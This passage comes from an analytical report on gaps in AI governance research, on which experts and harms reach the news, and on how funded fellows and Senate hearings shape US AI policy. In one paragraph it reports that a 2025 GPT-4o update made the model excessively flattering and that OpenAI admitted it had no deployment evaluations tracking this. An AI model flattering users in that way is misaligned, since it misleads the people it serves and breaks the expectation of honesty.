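The searches also missed relevant work. Apart from papers gathered from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, the study could include a paper only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "generative model". It could therefore miss a law professor's paper that mentioned only "generative AI" and fair use. The listed copyright terms include "copyright law" and "data attribution" but not "copyright infringement". Silva counted 190 papers on copyright, consent and the origins of data.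 That category is broader and covers authors from any institution, but it makes up only 0.3% of the conference papers. Copyright is a small research topic, but larger than a count of five papers suggests.

### Work that companies keep private

These figures measure what companies publish, which may differ from what they study. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI report tests of a new model. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and the *Financial Times* has reported that the company slowed its releases for competitive reasons. Anthropic has a tool, Clio, that analyses users' conversations while protecting their privacy. A company could understand a harm well from such work, but reporters and officials can't cite findings it keeps internal.

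The study's authors have interests of their own. One of their funders, the Omidyar Network, belongs to the Humanity AI coalition, which funds work on near-term harms. One author, Tim O'Reilly, founded a publishing company, and publishers benefit from strong copyright protection. But the mistakes in the figures don't all favour the authors' case. The summary exaggerates the companies' neglect, while the study's text understates it for misinformation and medicine. The text puts the universities' lead at "3 or 5 times", but the table shows about six times.

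A peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), uses the same papers and dates, so it doesn't cover anything companies have published since March 2025.

### Commercial incentives and belief in existential risk

Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations for the companies' choices. The first is that a company gains from research that makes its models more useful, and has little reason to publish evidence that could reduce sales, invite regulation or help someone sue. The second is that alignment and evaluation research grew partly out of the belief that AI poses an existential risk, and people who hold that belief see the danger as coming from the model itself rather than from how businesses use it.

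The commercial explanation fits some of the table. Companies relatively often study hallucinations, which make a product worse for the customer, and rarely study misinformation, which mainly hurts other people. The explanation fits copyright less well, because universities face much less risk of a lawsuit over training data, yet they gave the subject no larger a share of their papers than companies did. The gap in medical research may exist simply because Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington have medical schools.

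A dispute about OpenAI shows how hard it is to establish a motive. In 2025 an update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI admitted that it had no deployment evaluations specifically tracking this behaviour. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, considered it an honest technical mistake, arguing that OpenAI's culture favours useful answers over keeping people hooked. The AI Disclosures Project replied that competition for market share still explained why OpenAI released the update so quickly despite conflicting test results. They could both be right, since a company can mean well and still test too little because it is in a hurry.

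Very little of the safety research at leading conferences directly addresses existential or other catastrophic risks. Of the 2,182 safety papers Silva analyzed, 28 (1.3%) were mainly about control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Another 72% were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training.

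That doesn't rule out belief as a motive. Someone who fears extinction and someone who wants a politer chatbot may both work on alignment training, so a paper's topic is a poor guide to its author's motive. Silva also left out preprints and company reports, where researchers publish a lot of work on catastrophic risk. The concern with catastrophe is much clearer in companies' safety policies, which Silva notes mostly set limits for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions, as their policies also cover discrimination.

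Comparing companies with one another would be a fairer test of whether belief in existential risk leads them to neglect research on deployed products. That belief is presumably stronger at Anthropic than at Microsoft, while both need customers. If it drove the neglect, Anthropic should study deployed products less than Microsoft does. The table of risk areas doesn't allow this comparison because it pools all five companies.

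Neither explanation easily accounts for why universities also do little post-deployment research. Strauss and colleagues used two AI models to examine the testing papers more closely and found that only around 15% to 35% dealt substantively with real use. The share was about the same for companies and universities. In Silva's data, 0.8% of safety papers and 4.8% of ethics papers drew on deployed systems. Universities have no product to protect, but they have trouble getting data on real use.

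### Who can see how people use AI

AI companies hold records of what users ask, what the model replies, what goes wrong and how long people use the product. Outside researchers mostly rely on press reports of incidents, old collections of chats and their own tests of public models. These sources can show that a harm happens, but measuring how common it is usually requires records from a large, representative set of users.

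Companies have reasons to keep such logs private, since the logs may contain evidence of bias or manipulation that could be used in court, and competitors would like to see them. Strauss and colleagues propose tiered access for high-risk uses. Academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies that took part would get some protection from liability. The model is American banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions and shields them from lawsuits when they do so in good faith.

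Strauss and colleagues think companies could do this with little extra effort, because they already collect the data. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than the software. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) drew on complete chat histories that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated. Software removed names on each donor's device before upload. The researchers still decided not to release the conversations publicly, because the life events people mention can identify them even without a name.

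Researchers can work without a company's permission when users donate their conversations. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from paid volunteers. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined companion chatbots, an area where Strauss and colleagues had found no papers on addiction or relationships with AI. It started with 553 donated conversations from Replika and Character.AI and kept 145 after removing short ones and role play unrelated to the user's real identity. Because users choose what to donate, the sample can show how the chatbots respond to vulnerable people but not how many vulnerable people use them.

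### Two communities that seldom write together

Most AI safety and AI ethics researchers publish with others in their own field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these using 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, checked the results with a language model, and kept 6,442 papers on either subject. They then linked co-authors in a network of 4,564 people, which left out anyone with only one paper.

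The main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. In this network, it is the share of collaborations between authors from the same community, which was 83.1%. If authors in two communities of similar size chose collaborators regardless of community, the share would be about 50%.

Roytburg and Miller tested whether chance could explain the 83.1% homophily figure. They kept every collaboration in place, reassigned the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random and recalculated homophily, repeating this 1,000 times. The probability of random labels producing a figure that high was well below 1%.

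The divide is real, but 83.1% may overstate it. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the authors in the network as "mixed" because their work matched terms from both lists. The study also reports homophily of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, which combine to give exactly 83.1% if there are only two groups. The calculation seems to have either left out the mixed authors, who are the most likely to connect the communities, or put each of them on one side.

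Another prominent figure is much weaker evidence. The study's abstract states that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the communities, but the underlying table covers authors, not papers. In that table, 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety researchers to ethics researchers pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. The figure is almost as high, 86.4%, when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, because well-connected people lie on most short routes through a network like this, whatever the labels are.

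The distances between researchers also show a less clear-cut divide than the headline result. Chains of up to five collaborations connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random, but they connect only 15.0% of pairs within ethics. Ethics researchers are poorly connected to each other as well as to safety researchers.

The divide between ethics and safety research also depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. Silva reclassified 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers and agreed with 81% of their ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. Silva reserved "safety" for highly capable systems and severe risks, so most of the other papers they had labeled safety went into general machine learning or a category for reliability and explanation. Some of the divide may therefore be between fairness researchers and engineers who work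 on ordinary reliability, and unrelated to arguments about extinction.

Silva's main subject is racism against Black people, and research on it includes problems that can be missed because they belong partly to AI safety and partly to AI ethics. For example, filters that remove toxic language can treat African American English as offensive. Papers on this problem study harm from a safety measure but describe it as an ethics issue. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms.

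Researchers in the two fields ignore each other's work far more often than they attack it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score how far 3,555 papers engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers, under 1%, as radical confrontation. Their own scores agreed only moderately with the model's at first, and agreement improved after they read its reasons and revised some of their judgements. The disengagement may also be less of a problem than it sounds, since a paper on a new fairness formula has no particular need to discuss loss of control. They also found that both fields work on transparency, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance.

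Different foundations pay for safety and ethics research, which may have contributed to the split, but Roytburg and Miller's data contain no information about funding, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list its influence as an open question. The split could also have arisen because people tend to write with colleagues from their own department and meet collaborators at their own conferences. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how the fields took shape from the mid-2010s around different concerns, with safety starting from alignment and ethics from principles such as fairness and privacy. Funders may simply have supported two groups that already existed.

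Measuring the effect of funding would require following researchers over time to see whether their topics and co-authors change after a grant, compared with those of similar researchers who didn't get one. Some of the data for this exist. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) identified the funders of AI papers and found that papers funded by Big Tech were more cited and more insular. This correlation doesn't show that the funding caused the difference, because companies may choose to fund researchers who were already successful and close to the industry.

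## Which experts and which harms reach the news

Few voters read research papers. Most of what they learn from experts about AI reaches them through journalists, who decide which announcements to cover and whom to quote.

### How a story gets its experts

News stories about AI often start with a company. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Brennen and Nielsen of Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles concerned industry products, announcements or initiatives. Industry also supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice the share from universities (17%). These figures predate ChatGPT by four years and describe an earlier period of coverage, but the institute's follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), helps explain why industry features so heavily in the news.

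Companies have press offices that many universities can't match. One British technology journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some journalists the institute interviewed strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly.

The reporter then needs an authority to quote, often on a tight deadline. A new source takes time to find and may say nothing usable, so reporters go back to people who answer quickly and speak well. Some also reuse quotations from press releases or other outlets' articles, which one tabloid reporter described as "bridging the line with stealing". An expert who appears in one article is therefore likely to appear in several more, even if no other reporter contacts them.

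Reporters at tabloids and online outlets told the institute that they had traffic targets, which narrow the choice of subjects further by pushing them towards those that have drawn readers before. A few reporters also write a large part of the coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a study in which one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets.

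To see which academics get news coverage, the institute listed the 150 most-cited AI researchers at British universities and the 150 most-cited at American ones, then searched 114 news outlets for their names. In each country, ten people received at least 70% of the mentions and more than half received none. Researchers with industry ties made up 16% of the list and received 18.3% of the academic citations, but they got 64.8% of the news mentions. The ties may not have caused the coverage, because technology companies had been hiring prominent academics, and some of these people may have been well known before they had those ties.

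### Who appears in AI coverage

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) describes a project, the New Protagonist Network, that counted the people in the *New York Times*'s AI coverage from January to March 2024. Of the people the *Times* quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. The other 33% came from government, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Barakat also noticed that the *Times* called people from the industry "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

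The two studies don't establish that industry's share doubled between 2018 and 2024, because they cover different countries and outlets, and Barakat doesn't say how many articles the network read. Some of the people quoted were probably also the subject of the story. If a reporter covers a lawsuit against a technology company, the company's reply counts as an industry voice, even though the company is quoted as a party to the lawsuit rather than as an expert.

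A much larger count has the same difficulty. García-García, Chaqués-Bonafont and Fernández-i-Marín (2026), in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Echoes of influence’*, used a language model to find the organisations named in 37,954 articles on AI published between 2018 and 2024 in eight leading newspapers from Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States. The last column of the table is calculated from their totals.

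| Type of organisation | Articles that name at least one | Share of all mentions of these four types |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 89.2% | 74.6% |
| Universities and research institutions | 50.2% | 16.0% |
| Nongovernmental and consumer organisations | 31.6% | 8.6% |
| Trade unions | 3.8% | 0.8% |

Companies dominate the mentions partly because it's hard to write about ChatGPT without naming OpenAI. The model also rated the tone of each mention. Mentions of companies were slightly negative on balance in the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and the tone in all eight newspapers was more favourable towards academics than towards companies.

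Newspapers in the same country can differ a good deal in how often their AI coverage mentions trade unions. The *Guardian* named one in 9.7% of its AI articles and the *Times* in only 2.7%.

In *Media representation of AI in Italy*, Carrer and Chiusi (2026) studied which sources four Italian newspapers used and how they used them. The study covered 563 articles printed between May and mid-August 2024, the period in which the European Union formally adopted its AI Act. They found that technology companies and "innovators" dominated, and that critical voices from civil society were absent, as were people harmed by AI. The newspapers hardly discussed what the new law contained, even as they and their experts called for "rules" on AI.

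Carrer and Chiusi's finding on civil society seems to conflict with the larger count, in which two of the same newspapers, *Corriere della Sera* and *La Repubblica*, each named a nongovernmental organisation in about 24% of AI articles. Both can be true, because a newspaper can name an organisation without asking for its views, and many nongovernmental organisations have no criticism of AI to offer. Carrer and Chiusi wrote their study for the Hermes Center, a digital rights group that would like organisations such as itself to appear more often.

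### How Canadian newspapers cooled the controversy

Canadian reporters also relied on a small circle of sources. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) draws on newspaper coverage from 2012 to 2021 and interviews with journalists. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the technique behind modern AI, was mentioned nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The most-cited critic, the physicist Stephen Hawking, was mentioned 71 times, and social scientists were conspicuously absent. One journalist asked who could be better to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it".

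*Freezing out* (2023), by the same three researchers, calls the result a "cold controversy". Scholars were arguing about AI's effects, but mainstream coverage usually left those arguments out and emphasised AI's benefits and economic potential. The paper connects this with national policy. Canada had committed more than $1 billion of public money to AI, and many of the scientists whom reporters quoted held senior posts in the organisations that promoted or funded it. The coverage included few critics, but that doesn't show that anyone meant to keep them out. Reporters' habit of calling the people who build AI might be enough to explain it.

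Two of the scientists Canadian newspapers relied on most, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, later became prominent for their warnings. In 2023 Bengio signed the pause letter and Hinton signed the extinction statement. Reporters had been quoting both for years, which probably helped their warnings get into the news. If so, reporters' reliance on the same scientists favoured optimism at first and alarm later.

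Dandurand and colleagues argue that coverage of the pause letter overshadowed documented harms such as racism and the exploitation of workers. Their newspaper data stop in 2021, before the letter was published, so this is their opinion rather than a measured result.

Ryazanov and colleagues compared 5,846 articles published on popular, free English-language news sites in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. The amount of AI coverage rose tenfold. Experts and political leaders became more prominent in it, and writers more often linked AI with danger. But the second period ran until the end of May 2023, so it includes the pause letter, and the researchers didn't try to separate the letter's effect from ChatGPT's.

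News coverage of AI can include these harms and still be mostly positive. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen considers Nirit Weiss-Blatt's complaint that journalists play up extinction and so divert attention from current problems. Nielsen accepts that such articles exist but cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Much of the research Nielsen discusses predates ChatGPT, though, so it addresses complaints about coverage in the 2010s better than complaints about coverage in 2023.

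### The Swedish opinion pieces

Bruinsma and colleagues recorded who wrote Swedish opinion pieces about AI and which harms each writer raised, a link that counts of sources don't show. They found 318 pieces published between January 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 that were really about it. They classified a piece as being about risk only if risk was part of its core argument.

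| Author's affiliation | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and university combined | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Nongovernmental organisation | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politics | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| All | 11 | 31 | 32 |

(For every group except the university authors, the total that the study prints differs from the sum of its row by one or two pieces, so a few pieces may be in the wrong row.)

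Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, and industry authors wrote one. Even counting the combined group, industry contributed to only three. When people from industry wrote about AI, they mostly didn't argue about risk at all. These findings don't fit some critics' claim that the AI industry drives talk of catastrophe, if that means that people from companies write the warnings.

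Computer scientists, the academics closest to the technology, wrote none of the 11 pieces on long-term risk. Nearly all of the computer scientists who wrote about AI chose short-term risk. The academics who did write about long-term risk worked mainly in mathematics, economics and philosophy, and one mathematician wrote four of the pieces.

Industry could still have an influence that doesn't show in a list of authors, for example through grants to academics or statements by company executives that academics then reacted to. But at least one of the pieces is hard to see as industry publicity, since it accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. The critics' claim is mainly about the heads of a few American laboratories, who had little reason to write for Swedish opinion pages. The Swedish evidence therefore counts against the claim that industry people everywhere spread the alarm,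 but has little bearing on a narrower claim about OpenAI or Anthropic.

The sample is too small to conclude that Swedish industry authors avoid long-term risk. If the 11 long-term labels had fallen at random among the 74 pieces, industry authors would have received one or none about a quarter of the time. One person's decisions also matter a great deal in a sample this small. Without the mathematician, there would have been seven pieces on long-term risk.

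The three readers divided the pieces between them, so the study can't show how often two readers would have agreed on a label. One reader, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the pieces, including one whose Swedish headline means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Another reader classified those two. Opinion pages depend on what people submit and what editors accept, and may not resemble the news pages, where reporters choose whom to quote.

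Articles on both kinds of risk became more common after ChatGPT's release, but those on short-term risk increased more. In these newspapers, at least, the extinction debate didn't stop people from writing about short-term risks.

### Which harms the news covers

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the 16,312 articles that described negative effects of AI and to summarise each effect. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand. They started with a list of risks drawn from government and company policies and added 16 categories for harms not on the list, including existential risk. They then used GPT-4o to sort the remaining summaries.

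| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, bias, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, loss of human creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, instructions for weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

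Existential risk came fifth of six, appearing in about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of the 42,853 the researchers started with. Its share of articles on negative effects was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and lowest in Africa.

The ranking omits six of the researchers' 12 broad categories because GPT-4o was too poor at recognising them. One of the six covered performance failures, so the table has no row for reliability. Across all the categories, the model's agreement with the human labels was only 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement. The existential category is narrower than catastrophic risk, because an article about a chatbot that helps someone build a biological weapon would count under content safety.

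Counting articles also gives a passing sentence about extinction the same weight as a front-page story. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers that all compared AI with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. Readers may remember these comparisons longer than a paragraph about data protection, even if the comparisons appear less often.

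Carrer and Chiusi found that Italian newspapers often discussed AI's risks in "existential, speculative, or philosophical terms" and treated them as future threats, while presenting its benefits as real and already here. These risks included worries about human autonomy and creativity, many of which Allaham and colleagues would have classed as cognitive, so the finding conflicts less than it first appears with the low figure for existential risk. The main exception to the focus on future threats was copyright, which newspapers covered as a present harm and which directly affects their own business.

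The same team's second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), used seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o handled these much better, scoring 0.90 on a test of 300 summaries. The study covered 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Taking the six countries together, the shares were:

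| Category | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 36% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19% |
| Misinformation | 19% |
| Privacy and security | 15% |
| Human–computer interaction | 9% |

Nearly two-thirds of the articles were American, so the combined ranking of harms largely follows American coverage. Socioeconomic harms ranked first in the United States and South Africa, but misuse ranked first in the other four countries.

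This scheme has no separate category for existential risk. Loss of control falls under system safety, along with ordinary unreliability such as a chatbot's arithmetic errors. The 19% for system safety would therefore include both those errors and AI causing human extinction, and the published shares don't separate them.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in the United States

The AI risks that American outlets covered differed clearly by political leaning. Allaham and colleagues classified outlets using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets. Among the outlets rated furthest to the right, 43.1% of articles on AI risks covered misuse and 25.7% covered socioeconomic and environmental harms. Among those rated furthest to the left, the shares were 36.2% and 36.7%.

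Right-wing outlets covered discrimination and toxicity more often than left-wing outlets did, in 36.1% of articles compared with 24.9%, but the two groups mostly wrote about different victims. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT's training might skew it against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that disadvantaged applicants of colour, and on Porcha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match when she was eight months pregnant. Both sets of readers could therefore support a politician's promise to tackle AI bias while disagreeing about which bias to tackle.

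When they covered system safety, left-wing outlets wrote about models that lacked ability or had guardrails that were easy to break, while right-wing outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control. The 27-country study found a similar but weaker pattern, with existential risk appearing in 9.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8% of those from left-wing ones.

These contrasts rest on a few websites. Right-wing outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles, and roughly three-quarters of those came from Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller. In Oceania, existential risk appeared in 23.1% of articles from right-wing outlets, the highest share for any group in the 27-country study, but that could represent as few as three articles out of 13.

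## How outside experts reach lawmakers and regulators

Officials follow the news and also hear from experts directly. An expert can join a senator's staff on a fellowship, testify at a hearing or send written comments to a government agency. Whoever pays that expert may gain some influence over which harms officials work on.

### Regulatory capture and information capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know little about AI get help from big technology companies, which have interests of their own. The paper cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines regulatory capture as the process by which special interests affect what the state does. This definition is broad enough to include a patients' group persuading a health ministry to test medical chatbots.

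Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Many people use the term more narrowly, following the economist George Stigler's 1971 account, in which established companies welcome strict rules that keep competitors out. Wei and colleagues also include cases where companies weaken rules or prevent them.

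Capture is hard to prove under this definition because people disagree about what the public interest requires. When Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

Information capture is control over what policymakers know. Wei and colleagues divide it into three forms. In agenda-setting, companies draw attention to some problems and away from others. In information management, they withhold information or share it selectively. In information overload, they send officials more information than anyone can check. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who wrote about information capture before the AI debate, was mainly concerned with overload.

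### Seventeen interviews about industry influence

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups in January and February 2024. They showed each interviewee a list of channels through which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. One of the 17 interviews was with a group, so the table counts interviews rather than people.

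| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer attention towards or away from problems | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby and meet policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or share it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for executives and engineers | 7 |
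| Media capture | Influence journalists and news outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money or favours to politicians | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Deliberately slow down official processes | 1 |
| Information overload | Send more material than officials can assess | 1 |
| Private threats | Threaten officials with lawsuits or other harm | 0 |

Five other channels each came up in three to six interviews: the "revolving door" of jobs between government and industry, shared group identity, personal networks, influence over private auditors and standards bodies, and public relations.

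The examples of agenda-setting show how companies might influence which harms get attention. One interviewee described companies holding workshops for policymakers on what the main risks of AI are. An AI ethics researcher said that the focus on generated text and images lets policing, surveillance and military uses go unnoticed. The same researcher complained that companies treat diversity in generated images as the main test of AI ethics, at the expense of concerns such as job losses and inequality. In the researcher's two examples, attention moves from one near-term harm to another without anyone needing to raise the risk of extinction.

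Information management matters especially for copyright. Interviewees complained that companies disclose little about their training data, which makes it harder for officials to find out whose work the companies copied.

The counts show which channels these experts noticed, but not how much those channels changed policy. Wei and colleagues didn't approach anyone then working for a general-purpose AI developer, and lobbying is easier to notice than a private threat. Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that companies would bring about weak rules or none, and only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation to affect competition.

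Wei and colleagues also left out influence from groups other than companies. Their table therefore can't settle the argument about the best-known AI fellowships in Washington, which depend mostly on philanthropy.

### Fellows in Congress and federal agencies

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that trains specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies and places them in policy jobs. The Chronicle of Philanthropy profiled it in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), when it was about a year old.

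According to a fellowship listing at Rutgers, Horizon gives its fellows policy training, mentoring and help finding a host, which can be a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. Horizon then funds each fellow for one or two years of full-time work, so a congressional office can get a specialist without paying the salary. The host supervises and directs the fellow's work (Opportunity Desk, 2026).

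The Horizons Fellowship pays well by the standards of junior government jobs. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Each also receives $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development.

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading Congress's inquiry into AI regulation, and his three main allies on AI legislation each had one of these fellows. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just helped to propose licences for AI developers. His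 fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay for such placements.

Critics cited by Politico feared that the programme's fellows would focus Congress on long-term risks and divert it from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, also argued that only a few companies could meet the demands of a licensing system, so licences would entrench the firms in Open Philanthropy's network. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* repeats her objection.

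Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. Its founders had run the fellowship as consultants to the foundation until they could set up their own legal entity and pay fellows directly. Levine denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing fellows.

Grant records show how much Horizon relied on the foundation's donors, though they don't contradict that denial. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from tax filings for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, gave the most, at $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage charitable accounts for other people, so the filings don't show who originally gave that money.

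Funders affect which subjects have expert staff even when they don't choose the fellows, because an office that wants a specialist in a subject no donor supports may have to pay the salary itself.

Horizon's supporters answer that Congress badly needs the help. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that less than 1% of AI PhD graduates go into government. It argues that technical knowledge protects against both too much regulation and too little. Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors, but its argument doesn't depend on fellows sharing any particular view of catastrophic risk. A fellow who understands how language models work can help a senator draft rules on false medical advice as well as bioweapons.

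Criticism also comes from people who want *more* attention to catastrophic risk. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, one commenter cites campaigner Holly Elmore's complaint that many of the movement's institutions avoid funding public campaigns for an AI pause because they want to protect their influence. If she is right, a fellowship might make catastrophic risk more prominent in Congress while making the most drastic responses to it less likely.

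None of these arguments includes evidence that a fellow changed a bill. Researchers could test for an effect by comparing offices that received a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one, and seeing which AI harms their later bills addressed. Counting bills only from offices with fellows would be misleading, because a senator who asks for an AI specialist probably planned to work on AI anyway.

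### Fellows backed by technology companies

Technology companies backed a parallel programme at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society that places researchers in Congress. Wei and colleagues cite a second Politico report from 2023, whose headline names Google and Microsoft as funders of important congressional staff in the AI debate. The AAAS programme fits the usual idea of industry influence better than Horizon does, because the companies would have to obey any rules the staff helped to write.

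Companies may have a legitimate reason to pay for such staff, since badly designed rules hurt them too. But a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise are less likely to attempt the most extreme forms of regulation. Specialists could be talking senators out of unworkable ideas, or they could be bringing the industry's assumptions with them. Critics of Horizon worry that its fellows will talk about the wrong risks, but company-backed fellows could weaken rules on every kind of harm.

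The philanthropic programme and the company-backed one can share institutions. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $150,000 from Horizon to AAAS and $240,000 to TechCongress, which runs another congressional fellowship, though the money may have been for something other than AI fellows.

Horizon has grown since the Politico report. Founders Pledge had counted more than 50 fellows, while Horizon's review of 2025 credits its programmes with moving over 150 people into technology policy in three years, as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The second figure covers other programmes as well as the fellowship, so the number of fellows may not have tripled. In 2026 Horizon was still recruiting and had placed fellows in the White House and the Department of War, so it has kept its access under an administration whose officials attack effective altruism.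 An effective altruism website lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks", though Horizon advertises work on emerging technology more generally.

### Six Senate hearings

A hearing is much shorter and more public than a fellowship. A committee chooses a subject and invites witnesses, who give prepared statements and then answer senators' questions. Reporters often attend, so a witness can reach the public and lawmakers on the same day.

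*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight held in 2023 and 2024 by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. The hearings had 21 witnesses and lasted 15 hours in total. Leach read the testimony for recurring ideas and concluded that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry".

Leach's own list of witnesses only partly supports that claim. Leach writes that ten of the 16 participants were industry representatives, but the list has 21 names and labels only eight of them solely as technology industry. The table groups the labels by hearing.

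| Hearing | Industry only | Partly or formerly industry | No industry label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Principles for regulation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Legislating on AI | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The future of journalism | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Election deepfakes | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Insiders' perspectives | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| All six | 8 | 5 | 8 |

Industry's share is therefore 38% on the narrow count and 62% on the wide count, which includes everyone with a present or past tie to industry. The wide count is hard to defend as a measure of industry representation because it includes Yoshua Bengio, a university scientist who had signed the pause letter; William Saunders, who had left OpenAI; and Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher who had criticised the letter for neglecting present harms.

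Leach's claim fits the first three hearings better, which dealt with AI regulation in general. Five of their nine witnesses were company executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the nine came from a trade union, a consumer group or a civil rights organisation.

The category "technology industry" also includes companies with different interests. The three executives at the hearing on election deepfakes ran small firms, Resemble AI, Reality Defender and Deep Media, which sell tools for detecting fake media. They had a commercial interest in senators taking deepfakes seriously, while a company that sells image generators might prefer that senators didn't.

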